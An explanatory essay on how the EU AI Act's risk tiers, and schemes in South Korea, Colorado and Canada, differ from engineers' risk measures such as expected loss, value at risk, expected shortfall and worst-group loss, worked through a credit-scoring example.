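# Regulatory risk tiers and engineers' risk measures in AI: where they diverge and how to translate between them

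## Two meanings of risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems into risk tiers, which are legal classes that determine what duties apply. A system's tier depends mostly on what it is for. Engineers and statisticians use "risk" to mean a quantity that measures how bad a system's outcomes are, taking account of how often each one happens. Lawyers and engineers can work for a long time without noticing this difference, but it matters when someone has to say whether a company that has complied with the law has also made its product less harmful.

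A consumer credit-scoring model uses facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and past payments, to estimate how likely that person is to repay a loan. A bank then uses the score to grant, price or refuse the loan. Under the Act this model is a high-risk system, which puts it in the most heavily regulated tier that the law still permits. It is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes AI systems whose purpose is to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score" (DLA Piper, 2026). *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the leasing industry's trade body Leaseurope, lists an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The Annex III entry contains no error rate or threshold, and according to the law firm William Fry, extra functions do not change the classification either.

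The engineers who built the model may see its risk quite differently. In an invented example, the bank counts a loss of €1,000 for every reliable applicant it turns away and €5,000 for every loan that goes bad. Out of 10,000 applications, the model wrongly rejects 300 people and approves 100 loans that default. The total loss is €800,000, or €80 per application. The engineers then rebuild the model and halve both kinds of error, which reduces the loss to €40 per application. By their measure the risk has halved, but the model is still legally classified as high-risk, and would be even if the loss fell to €4.

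### A label, a definition and an average

People use the word "risk" in three ways when they discuss a system like this one.

The lawyer's "high-risk" is a label attached to the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider (the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name) states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) traces the tiers to an abstract assessment by the EU's legislators and the European Commission, who judged whole kinds of use in advance. They assessed credit scoring in general and did not examine this bank's model.

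The Act also defines risk, in Article 3(2), in terms much closer to engineering. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines it as a "combination" of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The Act does not specify how to combine the two. The harms are also hard to quantify, because they include not only injury to health and safety but also interference with fundamental rights such as dignity, data protection and non-discrimination, which have no unit of measurement. The Commission needs the definition when it considers adding a use to Annex III, and providers need it when they manage the risks of a high-risk system. Yet Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for the calculation anywhere from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

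Risk can also mean the statistician's expected loss, which is the average loss with each outcome weighted by its probability. The €80 above is an estimate of one. Expected loss supplies the operation that Article 3(2) lacks, because it multiplies each loss by its probability and adds the results. A one-in-10,000 chance of an €800,000 disaster also comes to €80, so on this measure the rare disaster is as risky as the frequent small mistakes, a conclusion many lawyers would resist.

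An expected loss also depends on whose loss is counted and on uncertain estimates. The €1,000 in the example is the bank's forgone profit. The applicant who wanted the loan for a car to get to work may lose far more. If the engineers used the applicant's loss instead, the expected loss would change even though the model had not. The count of 300 wrong refusals is uncertain because a bank sees who repays only among the people it lends to, so it has to estimate whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

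In these three uses, risk means either a class that a system belongs to or a quantity that it has. Article 3(2) describes risk as a quantity, but the statute mainly assigns systems to classes, and the legislators drew up those classes without publishing a way to compute that quantity.

### The four tiers and the case for them

The pyramid on the European Commission's *AI Act* page has four levels. The top level contains nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The second level contains high-risk systems, which are either safety-relevant AI in products that EU law already regulates (Annex I) or AI for a listed use (Annex III), such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or, as here, judging creditworthiness. This level carries most of the Act's duties, some of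 which fall on the bank as well as the provider. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, notes that anyone who uses AI to evaluate creditworthiness must first assess the impact on fundamental rights. The third level contains systems with only transparency duties, such as chatbots and generators of synthetic images, text or sound. Everything else is minimal-risk and has no mandatory requirements. Some legal scholars do not accept the transparency group as a separate level of risk, and Gasiola and colleagues leave it out of their count. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall under a separate set of rules that depend on capability.

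The tiers contain judgements about what a use is worth, so they are more than rough estimates of expected loss. The ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for medical and safety purposes, and Gasiola and colleagues point out that the intrusion on the worker is just as severe in the excepted cases. The legislators decided that protecting someone's physical safety could justify that intrusion, but a manager's curiosity could not. They also weighed the burden of regulation, and added no rules for the minimal tier because they judged that the burden would outweigh the benefit. They would have had to make both judgements even with an accurate measurement of harm.

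There are also practical reasons, and the best may be timing. An official can classify a credit model on the day it reaches the market. Measuring its actual losses takes much longer, because loans can take years to go bad. The model refuses people during those years, so a legislator who waits for outcome data lets some of the harm happen first.

Categories also help companies plan. A firm considering a credit model knows which tier it will be in before it writes any code, and can budget for it. Credit scoring is an easy case, though, and providers whose systems fall at the edges of the list still need a lawyer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, rewrote the definition of a "safety component" because the old wording did not let providers work out whether their systems qualified. By making this change, the Parliament and the Council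 treated predictability as important and admitted that the categories had not been providing it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) run past 450 numbered paragraphs, and they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

Checking a category is easier than checking a measurement. For most systems, an official can do much of the work of checking the category using the instructions for use and the sales brochure. To check an expected loss, the same official would need the bank's data, access to the model, the values the bank assigned to each kind of mistake, and some reason to believe that the test cases resemble future applicants.

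A provider could cheat when setting those values. In the example, the bank could cut the loss it assigns to a wrongly rejected applicant from €1,000 to €100. The expected loss would fall from €80 to €53 per application, though no applicant would be better off. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing a definition or measurement of risk that puts one's own system in a lower tier. They expect it wherever the law lets providers choose the method, because higher tiers carry more duties and providers want fewer. A list of uses mostly prevents this. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, but a provider cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) illustrate this with software that runs background checks on job applicants. Scoring a consumer's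 finances is also profiling, so the bank could not use the exemption however low its calculated loss.

A provider can still try to avoid the high-risk tier through wording, since it writes the documents that define the intended purpose. Under the European Commission's draft, a line in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses is not enough if the product's examples or marketing promote them, and any limits must be concrete and consistent across all the materials. The provider makes the first assessment, and market surveillance authorities supervise it. Classifying systems by intended purpose shifts gaming from numbers to wording, which helps the regulator considerably because an official can identify a misleading brochure by reading it.

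The drawback of this approach is that the tiers are coarse. A well-built credit model and a poorly built one fall into the same tier, and a poorly built system may carry no mandatory duties if regulators didn't think to list its use.

### The calendar as it stands

As of December 2026, the credit model's label does not yet impose any duties. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the Annex III duties and 2 August 2027 for those under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. DLA Piper notes that financial-services law already places strict rules on credit-scoring models, and that fitting the AI Act on top of them is one of the sector's main difficulties.

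According to the regulation's footnotes and signature block, the Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the two presidents signed on 8 July. The adopted text (European Parliament, 2026) confirms the 16 June date. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2025), a timeline by the Parliament's research service, instead gives 29 May 2026 as the date both institutions adopted it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) gives the delay for Annex III as seventeen months, but from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 is sixteen.

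| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit scoring |
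| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

In the regulation's opening recitals, the Parliament and the Council blame the delay on late standards, late guidance and member states that had not set up their supervisory authorities. The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law once the Official Journal has cited that standard. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

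Raposo thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus is mostly cosmetic, a way for the EU to gain time. "Cosmetic" seems fair for credit scoring, since the wording of its entry in Annex III is unchanged. It is less fair to the Omnibus as a whole, which narrowed the product-safety route into the high-risk tier and added a new prohibition.

The transitional rule can treat identical systems differently, which is odder than the delay itself. The European Union exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly (systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case). So a bank that puts a credit model into service in November 2027 can keep using it without meeting the new duties. A rival that launches an identical model in January 2028 must meet all of them, even though the two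 models make the same mistakes about the same kinds of people. If the first bank later redesigns its model to reject fewer reliable applicants, the duties will apply to that model too if the change is significant.

The newest prohibition, by contrast, can depend on how likely the harm is. It covers image generators made to undress people, but also general image generators if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider can therefore move a general tool out of the prohibited tier by making the harm rarer, so the legal class changes with the measured quantity. The credit model stayed in the same tier after engineers halved its errors, and legislators later moved a date without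 affecting those errors. Lawyers and engineers both need to know when a change in a system's tier, or in its provider's compliance, corresponds to a change in the harm that the system does.

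## How the law sorts AI systems into tiers

A bank that buys a credit-scoring model probably runs other AI, such as software that rates companies for business loans, a money-laundering detector, a chatbot and a spam filter. The AI Act can put these systems in different tiers. To find a system's tier, a provider can check the bans in Article 5, then the two routes into the high-risk tier in Article 6, then the exemption in Article 6(3), and finally the transparency duties in Article 50. A system that is not banned, high-risk or subject to transparency duties is minimal-risk.

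The Act covers software only if it is an AI system, meaning that it infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. The European Commission points out that not all automated decision-making meets this definition. Suppose a loan officer writes a fixed rule, such as refusing everyone who earns less than €25,000, and the bank's computers apply it. The rule is probably not AI, so the Act would not cover it, even if it turned away a larger number of reliable borrowers than the credit model does.

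The fullest account of how to classify a system is still the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. The Commission took comments until 23 July, a month longer than it first planned. It promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, but there was no sign of that version by early December. Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider who departs from it will need to document its reasons. That seems right, though the wording could still change, and probably should, because a few of the examples are awkward.

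### Prohibited practices

Article 5 comes first because if the Act prohibits a practice, there is no need to ask whether the system is also high-risk. The table follows the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Practice | What the ban covers | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour | Applies only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
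| Exploiting vulnerability | Distorting behaviour by exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Same harm condition |
| Social scoring | Scoring people over time on their behaviour or personality | Applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that someone will offend from profiling or personality traits alone | Tools that support a human assessment with a basis in verifiable facts |
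| Face scraping | Building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets; some law-enforcement work |
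| Live biometric identification | Police use in public spaces | Three purposes, with prior authorisation |
| Intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Generating or manipulating such material | Consent, for images of adults; general tools with adequate safeguards |

Only some of these bans depend on how likely harm is. A provider accused of manipulation can argue that its product was unlikely to cause significant harm. That defense isn't available to a company that scrapes faces from the internet, because the ban on that practice has no harm condition.

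Article 5 comes closest to an engineer's risk calculation in its rules on police use of live biometric identification, which matches people's faces, gait or other bodily features against a database as they pass, without their active involvement. The police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They must consider the "seriousness, probability and scale" of the harm that would follow if they did not use the system, and assess the consequences of using it for people's rights in the same terms. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if refused they must stop and delete all the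 data and results. Article 5 sets no units or threshold for this assessment. The result determines only whether the police may use the system on that occasion and does not change the product's tier.

A ban can cover one use of a system but not another. Article 5 normally prohibits the bank from running software on its call-centre lines to infer its employees' emotions from their voices. The ban should not apply if the bank uses the same software on its customers, since they are not in their workplace, but the system is then high-risk. The European Commission expects most systems that fall under an exception to a ban to be high-risk.

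The credit model should fall outside the ban on social scoring as long as it relies on financial facts relevant to repayment. If the bank began to score applicants on their behaviour in an unrelated part of life, the ban could apply, however accurate the scores were.

### AI in regulated products

Article 6(1) covers AI systems that meet two conditions. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated by an EU safety law listed in Annex I. That law must require an outside body to check the product before it goes on sale. The European Union tightened both conditions in July 2026.

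A component is now a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only provides convenience, efficiency, user assistance or better performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, an AI system that sends lifts to busy floors to reduce waiting only improves performance, so it is not a safety component unless a fault in it could move a lift while its doors were open. The failure condition depends on the consequences of a failure, which is unusual in Article 6, but not on how often the failure happens.

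The outside check must also concern health and safety. If a product needs one only because it might cause radio interference, the AI inside it does not become high-risk by this route.

Annex I divides products into two sections with different rules. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in Section A products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements must be introduced through each sector's own legislation. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must now write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI in an industrial robot can therefore still be classed as high-risk even though most of the Act no longer applies to it directly.

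### The eight areas of Annex III

Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems, and the credit model is high-risk under it. Annex III has eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Each area has an exhaustive list of specific uses, so belonging to an area is not enough to make a system high-risk.

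In paragraph 70 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under this list. Human involvement does not change what a system is for, so a bank cannot take its credit model off the list by having an employee approve every score. This closes a loophole, since an employee who sees hundreds of scores a day might approve them all. A system can be on the list before anyone uses it, because the provider must classify it before putting it on the market.

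A system's "intended" uses can include more than those the provider wants. Some providers market a general assistant as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission would treat such a system as intended for those uses too, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This stretches the meaning of "intended", because the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose. But without a rule like this, a provider could avoid the high-risk tier by describing its product vaguely.

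The entry for credit scoring applies to "natural persons", meaning human beings, not companies. A model that rates companies from their financial statements is therefore not high-risk, but one that rates both companies and individuals is. Self-employed people count as natural persons, but in one of the European Commission's examples, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business from business data alone falls outside the entry.

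When an owner personally backs a loan to their company, the Commission would leave the assessment of the owner off the list, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. Yet the owner could lose as much as any consumer if the company failed, and a model that misjudged the owner's finances would make the same kind of mistake as one that misjudged a consumer's. The example is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's preceding sentence, which exempts company models only if the provider does not intend them to evaluate natural persons' finances.

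A system's tier can also depend on who runs it. An accounting firm that detects money laundering to meet its own legal obligations acts on its own behalf, so its system is not high-risk under the law-enforcement heading. The bank's detector would presumably get the same treatment. If the police delegated the work to the firm, or asked for its help in specific cases, the firm would be acting on their behalf, and a system for one of the listed police uses would then be high-risk. The code and the rate of false alarms could be identical. The law has a reason to distinguish the two cases, since the police have powers over people that accountants lack. But a false alarm at a private firm can still lead to a report to the authorities, and it may make little difference to the person reported who owned the software.

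Small changes in function can also change a system's tier. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport chip only verifies identity, which Annex III excludes. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it performs remote biometric identification, which Annex III lists. Software that infers emotion from the rhythm of someone's typing uses biometric data, but software that infers it from the words they type does not.

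A provider might try to use these distinctions by dividing a system into modules that each look harmless alone. One could collect an applicant's records, another calculate a partial score, and a third turn the score into a recommendation. The Commission treats them as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual (paragraph 75). It applies the same approach to AI agents that carry out linked actions towards a high-risk purpose. A procedural module can still qualify for an exemption if it is genuinely separable and its outputs do not materially influence how anyone examines the case.

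### The filter

The exemption in Article 6(3), called the filter, lets a provider take a system with a listed use out of the high-risk tier if the system performs one of four kinds of task. The filter does not apply to AI in regulated products. Most of the examples below come from the Commission's draft.

| Task | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by grade level | Marking documents in a visa file as useful or less useful |
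| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Spotting anomalies in a teacher's grading | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

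AI systems that detect patterns are allowed the most influence over decisions. A human must finish the original assessment first, but someone may then change it based on the system's comparison if they review it properly. A system that improves finished work must not alter anyone's rights or economic position.

The four tasks are treated alike because a system performing any of them typically does not materially influence the decision, and so does not create a significant risk of harm. The European Commission says in paragraph 88 that a provider cannot prove low risk in some other way, because there is "no separate or independent assessment" of significant harm beyond the four conditions.

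The same rule can also help providers. A provider that meets one of the conditions does not have to measure harm, and the Commission accepts that some risks may remain. Suppose a university uses AI to sort applications into folders, and the software misfiles one in 200 so badly that nobody reads it. Sorting is a narrow procedural task, so the system could pass the filter, but an engineer counting losses would still include those applicants. The Commission asks for a narrow reading of the conditions, in light of the rule about material influence, and an authority might use that against a sorter with such a fault. But the conditions describe what the provider intends the system to do, which does not include misfiling applications.

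Profiling overrides all four conditions. A system profiles people if it processes personal data automatically to evaluate something about them, such as their reliability, health, finances or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height does not necessarily count, because it may involve no prediction or judgement. A customs system that uses shipping details to estimate whether goods break import rules does not count either, because it evaluates consignments rather than people.

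The person a system profiles need not be the person the decision concerns. The Commission describes a tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool might otherwise have passed the filter because it detects patterns, but it stays high-risk because it profiles the recruiters, however accurately it judges them.

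The provider applies the filter itself, without needing permission. It must write down the intended purpose, the listed use, the condition it relies on and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. The European Union shortened the registration form in July 2026 but kept both duties. An authority can ask for this written assessment at any time, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk rules.

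### Transparency duties and the remainder

Article 50 sets duties according to what a system does. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, such as the bank's chatbot, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic output in a form that machines can detect. An organisation that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. An organisation that uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people subject to it.

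These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The delay to the high-risk rules did not affect them, as the law firm Cobalt notes in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission published its guidance on Article 50 on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties took effect, as Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. A voluntary code of practice also covers marking.

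Some systems, such as the software that infers emotions from customers' voices, are high-risk and also have transparency duties under Article 50. Article 50 therefore does not work quite like a tier, which may be why some scholars do not count transparency as a level of risk.

The bank's remaining systems, its spam filter and its model for rating companies, are minimal-risk. Their providers and users have one light duty, which applies in every tier. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the July amendment they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. General-purpose models are classified separately, based partly on the amount of computation used in training.

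### Where likelihood and severity enter

The Annex III test does not consider a system's error rate, how many people it affects or what harm it has done. A credit model that a village lender uses for 50 customers is in the same tier as one that scores half a country. Where harm affects classification, as in the bans on manipulation or the definition of a safety component, the law requires a judgement about what is likely or possible but sets no numerical limit.

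Error can still be one of the reasons for putting a use on the list. The European Commission says remote biometric identification is listed partly because inaccurate systems can produce biased results and discriminate. It also says that people who feel watched may stop speaking or gathering freely. Perfect accuracy would not prevent that harm and might make it worse, and an error rate would not measure it.

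Probability and severity enter openly when the Commission changes the list. Article 7 lets it add a use to Annex III if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the systems already there. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* requires the Commission to take these matters into account:

- the system's intended purpose, how widely people use it or are likely to, and what data it processes
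- how autonomously it acts, and whether a human can override it
- harm it has already caused, or significant concerns about the likelihood of harm, as shown for example by reports to authorities
- how intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group
- whether people depend on the outcome and cannot reasonably opt out, and whether they are in a weak position compared with the organisation using the system
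- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
- the size and likelihood of the benefits
- whether existing EU law already offers redress or prevents the risk

An engineer would recognise much of this list, but might have left out the imbalance of power. An engineer would also want instructions for combining the items, but Article 7 gives them no weights and does not specify how large a benefit must be to offset a given harm. The threshold is also relative, because the Commission has to compare the risk of a new use with that of existing uses, for which no official measurement exists.

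The law does fix the answer to one criterion, by barring the Commission from regarding an outcome as easily reversible if it adversely affects health, safety or fundamental rights. If a wrong score violates an applicant's right to equal treatment, the outcome is not easily reversible, even if the bank corrects the score the next morning.

Removing a use from the list is harder than adding one. The Commission must find that the systems no longer pose any significant risk and that the removal would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. In principle, if credit models across Europe became far less harmful, the Commission could take credit scoring off the list. A single bank with an excellent model cannot get its own system removed this way, because Article 7 applies to kinds of use rather than individual systems.

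The Commission cannot add a ninth area by this procedure, so covering a serious harm outside the existing eight requires new legislation. The Parliament or the Council can block any change within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission can also amend the filter's conditions and must review the list every year. It may be some time before anyone sees how the Commission weighs the criteria, because Article 7 starts to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

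### South Korea, Colorado and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, though the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Like Annex III, the Act has a list, which includes energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loan screening and the evaluation of school pupils. A system on the list is "high-impact" if it may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The bank's credit model is a clear candidate because the list explicitly includes loan screening.

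Besides its list, the Korean definition leaves open whether a system has a significant effect, while the EU's draft guidelines reduce that question to four kinds of task. A Korean company therefore has more room to argue that its particular system does little harm, but it is less certain of the answer. It must check for itself whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. The Korean law has no tier of banned uses.

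Colorado classifies an AI system by the decision it affects. Under Senate Bill 24-205, which legislators passed in May 2024, a system is high-risk if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. Such a decision materially affects whether someone can get a loan, a job, housing, insurance, education, health care, legal services or an essential government service, or on what terms. A consumer credit model would qualify. Much like the EU's filter, the phrase "substantial factor" excludes software that plays no real part in the outcome. The law mainly targets discrimination, so it would do little about a model that treated every group equally badly.

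Legislators postponed the start of the Colorado law from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In spring 2026 they took up a replacement with a start date of 1 January 2027. It keeps the idea of a consequential decision and applies it to "automated decision-making technology".

Canada's scheme looks the most like measurement. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, including any that used AI to decide on student loans, but not to private banks. Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It covers, among other things, the kind of decision, the vulnerability of the people involved, the data, how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. Each answer carries points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level: up to 25% is level I, up to 50% is level II, up to 75% is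 level III, and anything higher is level IV. Higher levels have stricter requirements for review, explanation and human involvement.

A separate group of questions covers precautions. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points on these questions, the scheme deducts 15% from the system's impact score. The deduction would move a student-loan system with a raw score of 55% from level III to level II. Under the EU's Annex III test, a provider's precautions do not affect the tier.

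The Canadian score still differs greatly from an expected loss. Its points come from officials' answers about the system and its setting, and the questionnaire's designers chose how many points each answer is worth. A score of 60% does not mean twice as much harm as a score of 30%. If the department replaced its student-loan model with one that made half as many mistakes, the level would stay the same unless the change altered an answer on the questionnaire.

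## How engineers measure and limit harm

Engineers start from a particular system and ask what happens when people use it. They give each possible outcome a loss, a number that is larger for worse outcomes. They then summarise the losses in a single measure or set a limit on them. It is hard to decide how large the loss for a wrongly refused loan should be, but we assume here that someone has already done it.

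Two hypothetical systems with the same intended purpose illustrate why the choice of measure matters. In each use, System A has a 0.10 probability of causing a loss of 1, while System B has a 0.001 probability of causing a loss of 50. Otherwise, neither causes a loss. In 10,000 uses, A would cause about 1,000 small losses and B about ten large ones.

### Expected loss

Written as a formula, with p for the probability of each possible loss l, expected loss is

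E(L) = p₁l₁ + p₂l₂ + …

For A this is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, and for B it is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, so by this measure B has half the risk of A.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real system, so engineers estimate the expected loss by averaging the losses over recorded cases. Much of machine learning consists of adjusting a model until this average is small on the training data. The training average understates the expected loss because the engineers tuned the model to do well on those cases, so they calculate the average again on test cases that they kept out of training.

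The test average is a fair estimate only if the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet later. Statisticians usually assume that both come from the same probability distribution, and almost every guarantee engineers offer depends on some version of this assumption. A bank that tests its credit model on applicants from a year of low unemployment cannot rely on that assumption in a recession. Tests can also miss rare failures. A test of 500 cases has about a 61% chance of containing none of B's failures, and B's estimated loss would then be zero.

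Over many decisions, the total loss tends to be close to the number of decisions multiplied by the expected loss, so a bank needs to know the expected loss to forecast its credit losses. The case for using expected loss is weaker from the point of view of the people affected, because someone who suffers B's loss of 50 gets nothing back from the 999 people who lost nothing. A defender of expected loss can reply that if one loss of 50 is worse than fifty losses of 1, the engineers should have given it a number above 50. That seems right in principle, but people rarely agree on such numbers, and many engineers leave the losses as they are and change the measure.

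### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a system does not exceed with a stated probability β, such as 95%. It is the smallest value v for which

P(L ≤ v) ≥ β

System A causes a loss in 10% of cases, which is more than 5%, so its 95% VaR is 1. System B causes a loss in only 0.1% of cases, so its 95% VaR is 0, the same as for a system that never fails.

Losses beyond the chosen point can grow without changing VaR. If B's rare loss grew from 50 to 50 million, its 95% VaR would still be 0. A developer could lower a product's VaR by replacing frequent small failures with rare enormous ones. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that measures like VaR often underestimate the risk in the tail (the worst few outcomes) and that expected shortfall is better suited to it.

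Expected shortfall, which machine-learning researchers usually call CVaR, is the average loss in the worst x% of cases, for a stated x. Banks also use it. In the worst 5% of cases, A always has a loss of 1, so its expected shortfall is 1. B's worst 5% includes 0.1% with a loss of 50 and 4.9% with no loss, so its expected shortfall is also (0.001 × 50) / 0.05 = 1. Over the worst 1%, A's expected shortfall is still 1, but B's is (0.001 × 50) / 0.01 = 5.

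A and B tie at 5% by coincidence, and the preferred system depends on the share of worst cases considered. Mathematics gives no reason to choose one share over another. A regulator who looked at the worst 10% of cases would prefer B, whose expected shortfall there is 0.5 against A's 1, while one who looked at the worst 1% would prefer A.

The general formula, as given in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026), is

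ES(β) = the minimum over t of: t + E(max(L − t, 0)) / (1 − β)

Here t is a trial threshold, and the second term is the average excess over t divided by the tail probability, 1 − β. The minimum occurs when t equals the VaR. For B at β = 0.95, the VaR is 0, so the formula gives 0 + 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, as before. The formula is useful in training because an engineer can adjust t and the model together without first sorting all the losses.

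A shorter definition of expected shortfall is the average of all losses at or above the VaR. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) presents this definition and a more general one as if they were equal. They are equal when losses vary smoothly, but not for a system like B. B's 95% VaR is 0 and every loss is at or above 0, so the shorter definition averages all of them and gives 0.05 instead of 1. An auditor who used it would understate B's expected shortfall by a factor of 20. Labels can also mislead, because some researchers call this measure CVaR at 0.95, after the share of cases they leave out, and others call it CVaR at 0.05, after the share they average.

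Expected loss, VaR and expected shortfall are all weighted averages of a system's outcomes, ranked from best to worst. Expected loss puts equal weight on every outcome, expected shortfall puts equal weight on the worst 5% and none on the rest, and VaR puts all its weight on the outcome 95% of the way along the ranking. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the measures whose weights never fall as outcomes get worse. This group includes expected loss and expected shortfall but not VaR, which gives no weight to outcomes worse than the one at its chosen point.

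If one system's loss is no higher than another's at every point in the line-up, its risk is no higher on any of these measures. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B does better between the 90% and 99.9% points, where A already causes losses, and A does better beyond 99.9%. Systems like these can't be ranked until someone chooses a measure.

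Chittepu and colleagues use this idea to train language models, comparing a new model's harm scores with those of a reference model and requiring the new one to do better by a set amount. Their formula adds up the improvement wherever the new model does better but subtracts nothing where it does worse. If A were the reference and B the new model, the formula would give B an improvement of 0.099, even though B's worst cases are 50 times as bad. They acknowledge that a good score on this formula does not prove dominance. In their experiments, the method made responses less harmful than the usual limit on average harm did, including on an unfamiliar test set.

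### Worst-group loss and distributionally robust optimisation

An average can also hide who bears the losses. Suppose that 1,000 of the bank's 10,000 loan applicants are self-employed, and that the credit model's expected loss is €260 for each of them and €60 for everyone else. The overall figure is still €80 per application. The worst-group loss is the expected loss of whichever group g fares worst:

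Worst-group loss = the maximum over g of E(L | g)

In this case it is €260. If the engineers improved the model only for employed applicants, the expected loss would fall but the worst-group loss would not change.

To reduce worst-group loss, engineers can use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest expected loss on one distribution of cases. In DRO, the engineer specifies a set of possible distributions and looks for the model that does best on the least favourable one:

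minimise over models: the maximum over distributions Q in the set of E(L under Q)

If the set contains every possible mixture of the groups, the least favourable mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. The maximum is therefore the worst-group loss, as *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) explains. This gives some protection against a change in the mix of groups. If self-employed applicants went from 10% to 40% of the total, the bank's average loss would rise to €140, but no mix of applicants could raise it above €260 as long as the model did no worse within each group.

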